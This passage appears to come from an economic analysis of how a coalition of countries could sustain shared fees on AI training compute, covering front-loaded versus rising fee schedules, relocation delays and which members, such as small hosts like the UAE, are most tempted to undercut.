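Rising revenue gives countries a reason to keep an agreement on fees, because each has more to lose later if it breaks down. A large entry fee with no later payments removes that reason. A country that undercut the others in the first year would collect all the revenue the fee would ever raise, so not even two countries could keep the agreement. A front-loaded fee suits a single government worried about developers leaving, but it is the worst schedule for a group of governments that might undercut each other.

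Slow relocation makes agreements much easier to keep. If only a fifth of the other countries' training could move in the first year, a coalition of 29 would hold with constant revenue. Build times of two or three years therefore protect the coalition as well as the individual government, at least until countries have spare data centres.

Countries that host little training have the strongest incentive to undercut the coalition's fees. Suppose the coalition's total revenue is $100 million a year and one member hosts 3% of the training. If that member undercuts the others, it gains about $19 million in the first year and gives up future revenue worth $17 million. A country that hosts 72%, as the United States roughly does, would gain less than $6 million and give up more than $400 million. The countries most likely to undercut are therefore those like the UAE, which have few developers now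 but can build quickly. The coalition could pay them to stay in, or remove the gain by having the countries where customers are based collect any missing fee.

If training grows by 10% a year, revenue rises even with a constant fee per FLOP, which is enough to give each country more to lose later. A steep rise in the rate would make developers look for hosts outside the coalition, and the penalty on those hosts might not keep up, as in Nordhaus's model. A coalition could start with a low rate, raise it slowly while more countries joined, and stop before leaving became worth the penalty. Once revenue stopped growing, the agreement would be harder to keep. In the example, the largest coalition that could hold together would shrink from 15 countries to six, unless the members had a way to collect the missing fee by then.
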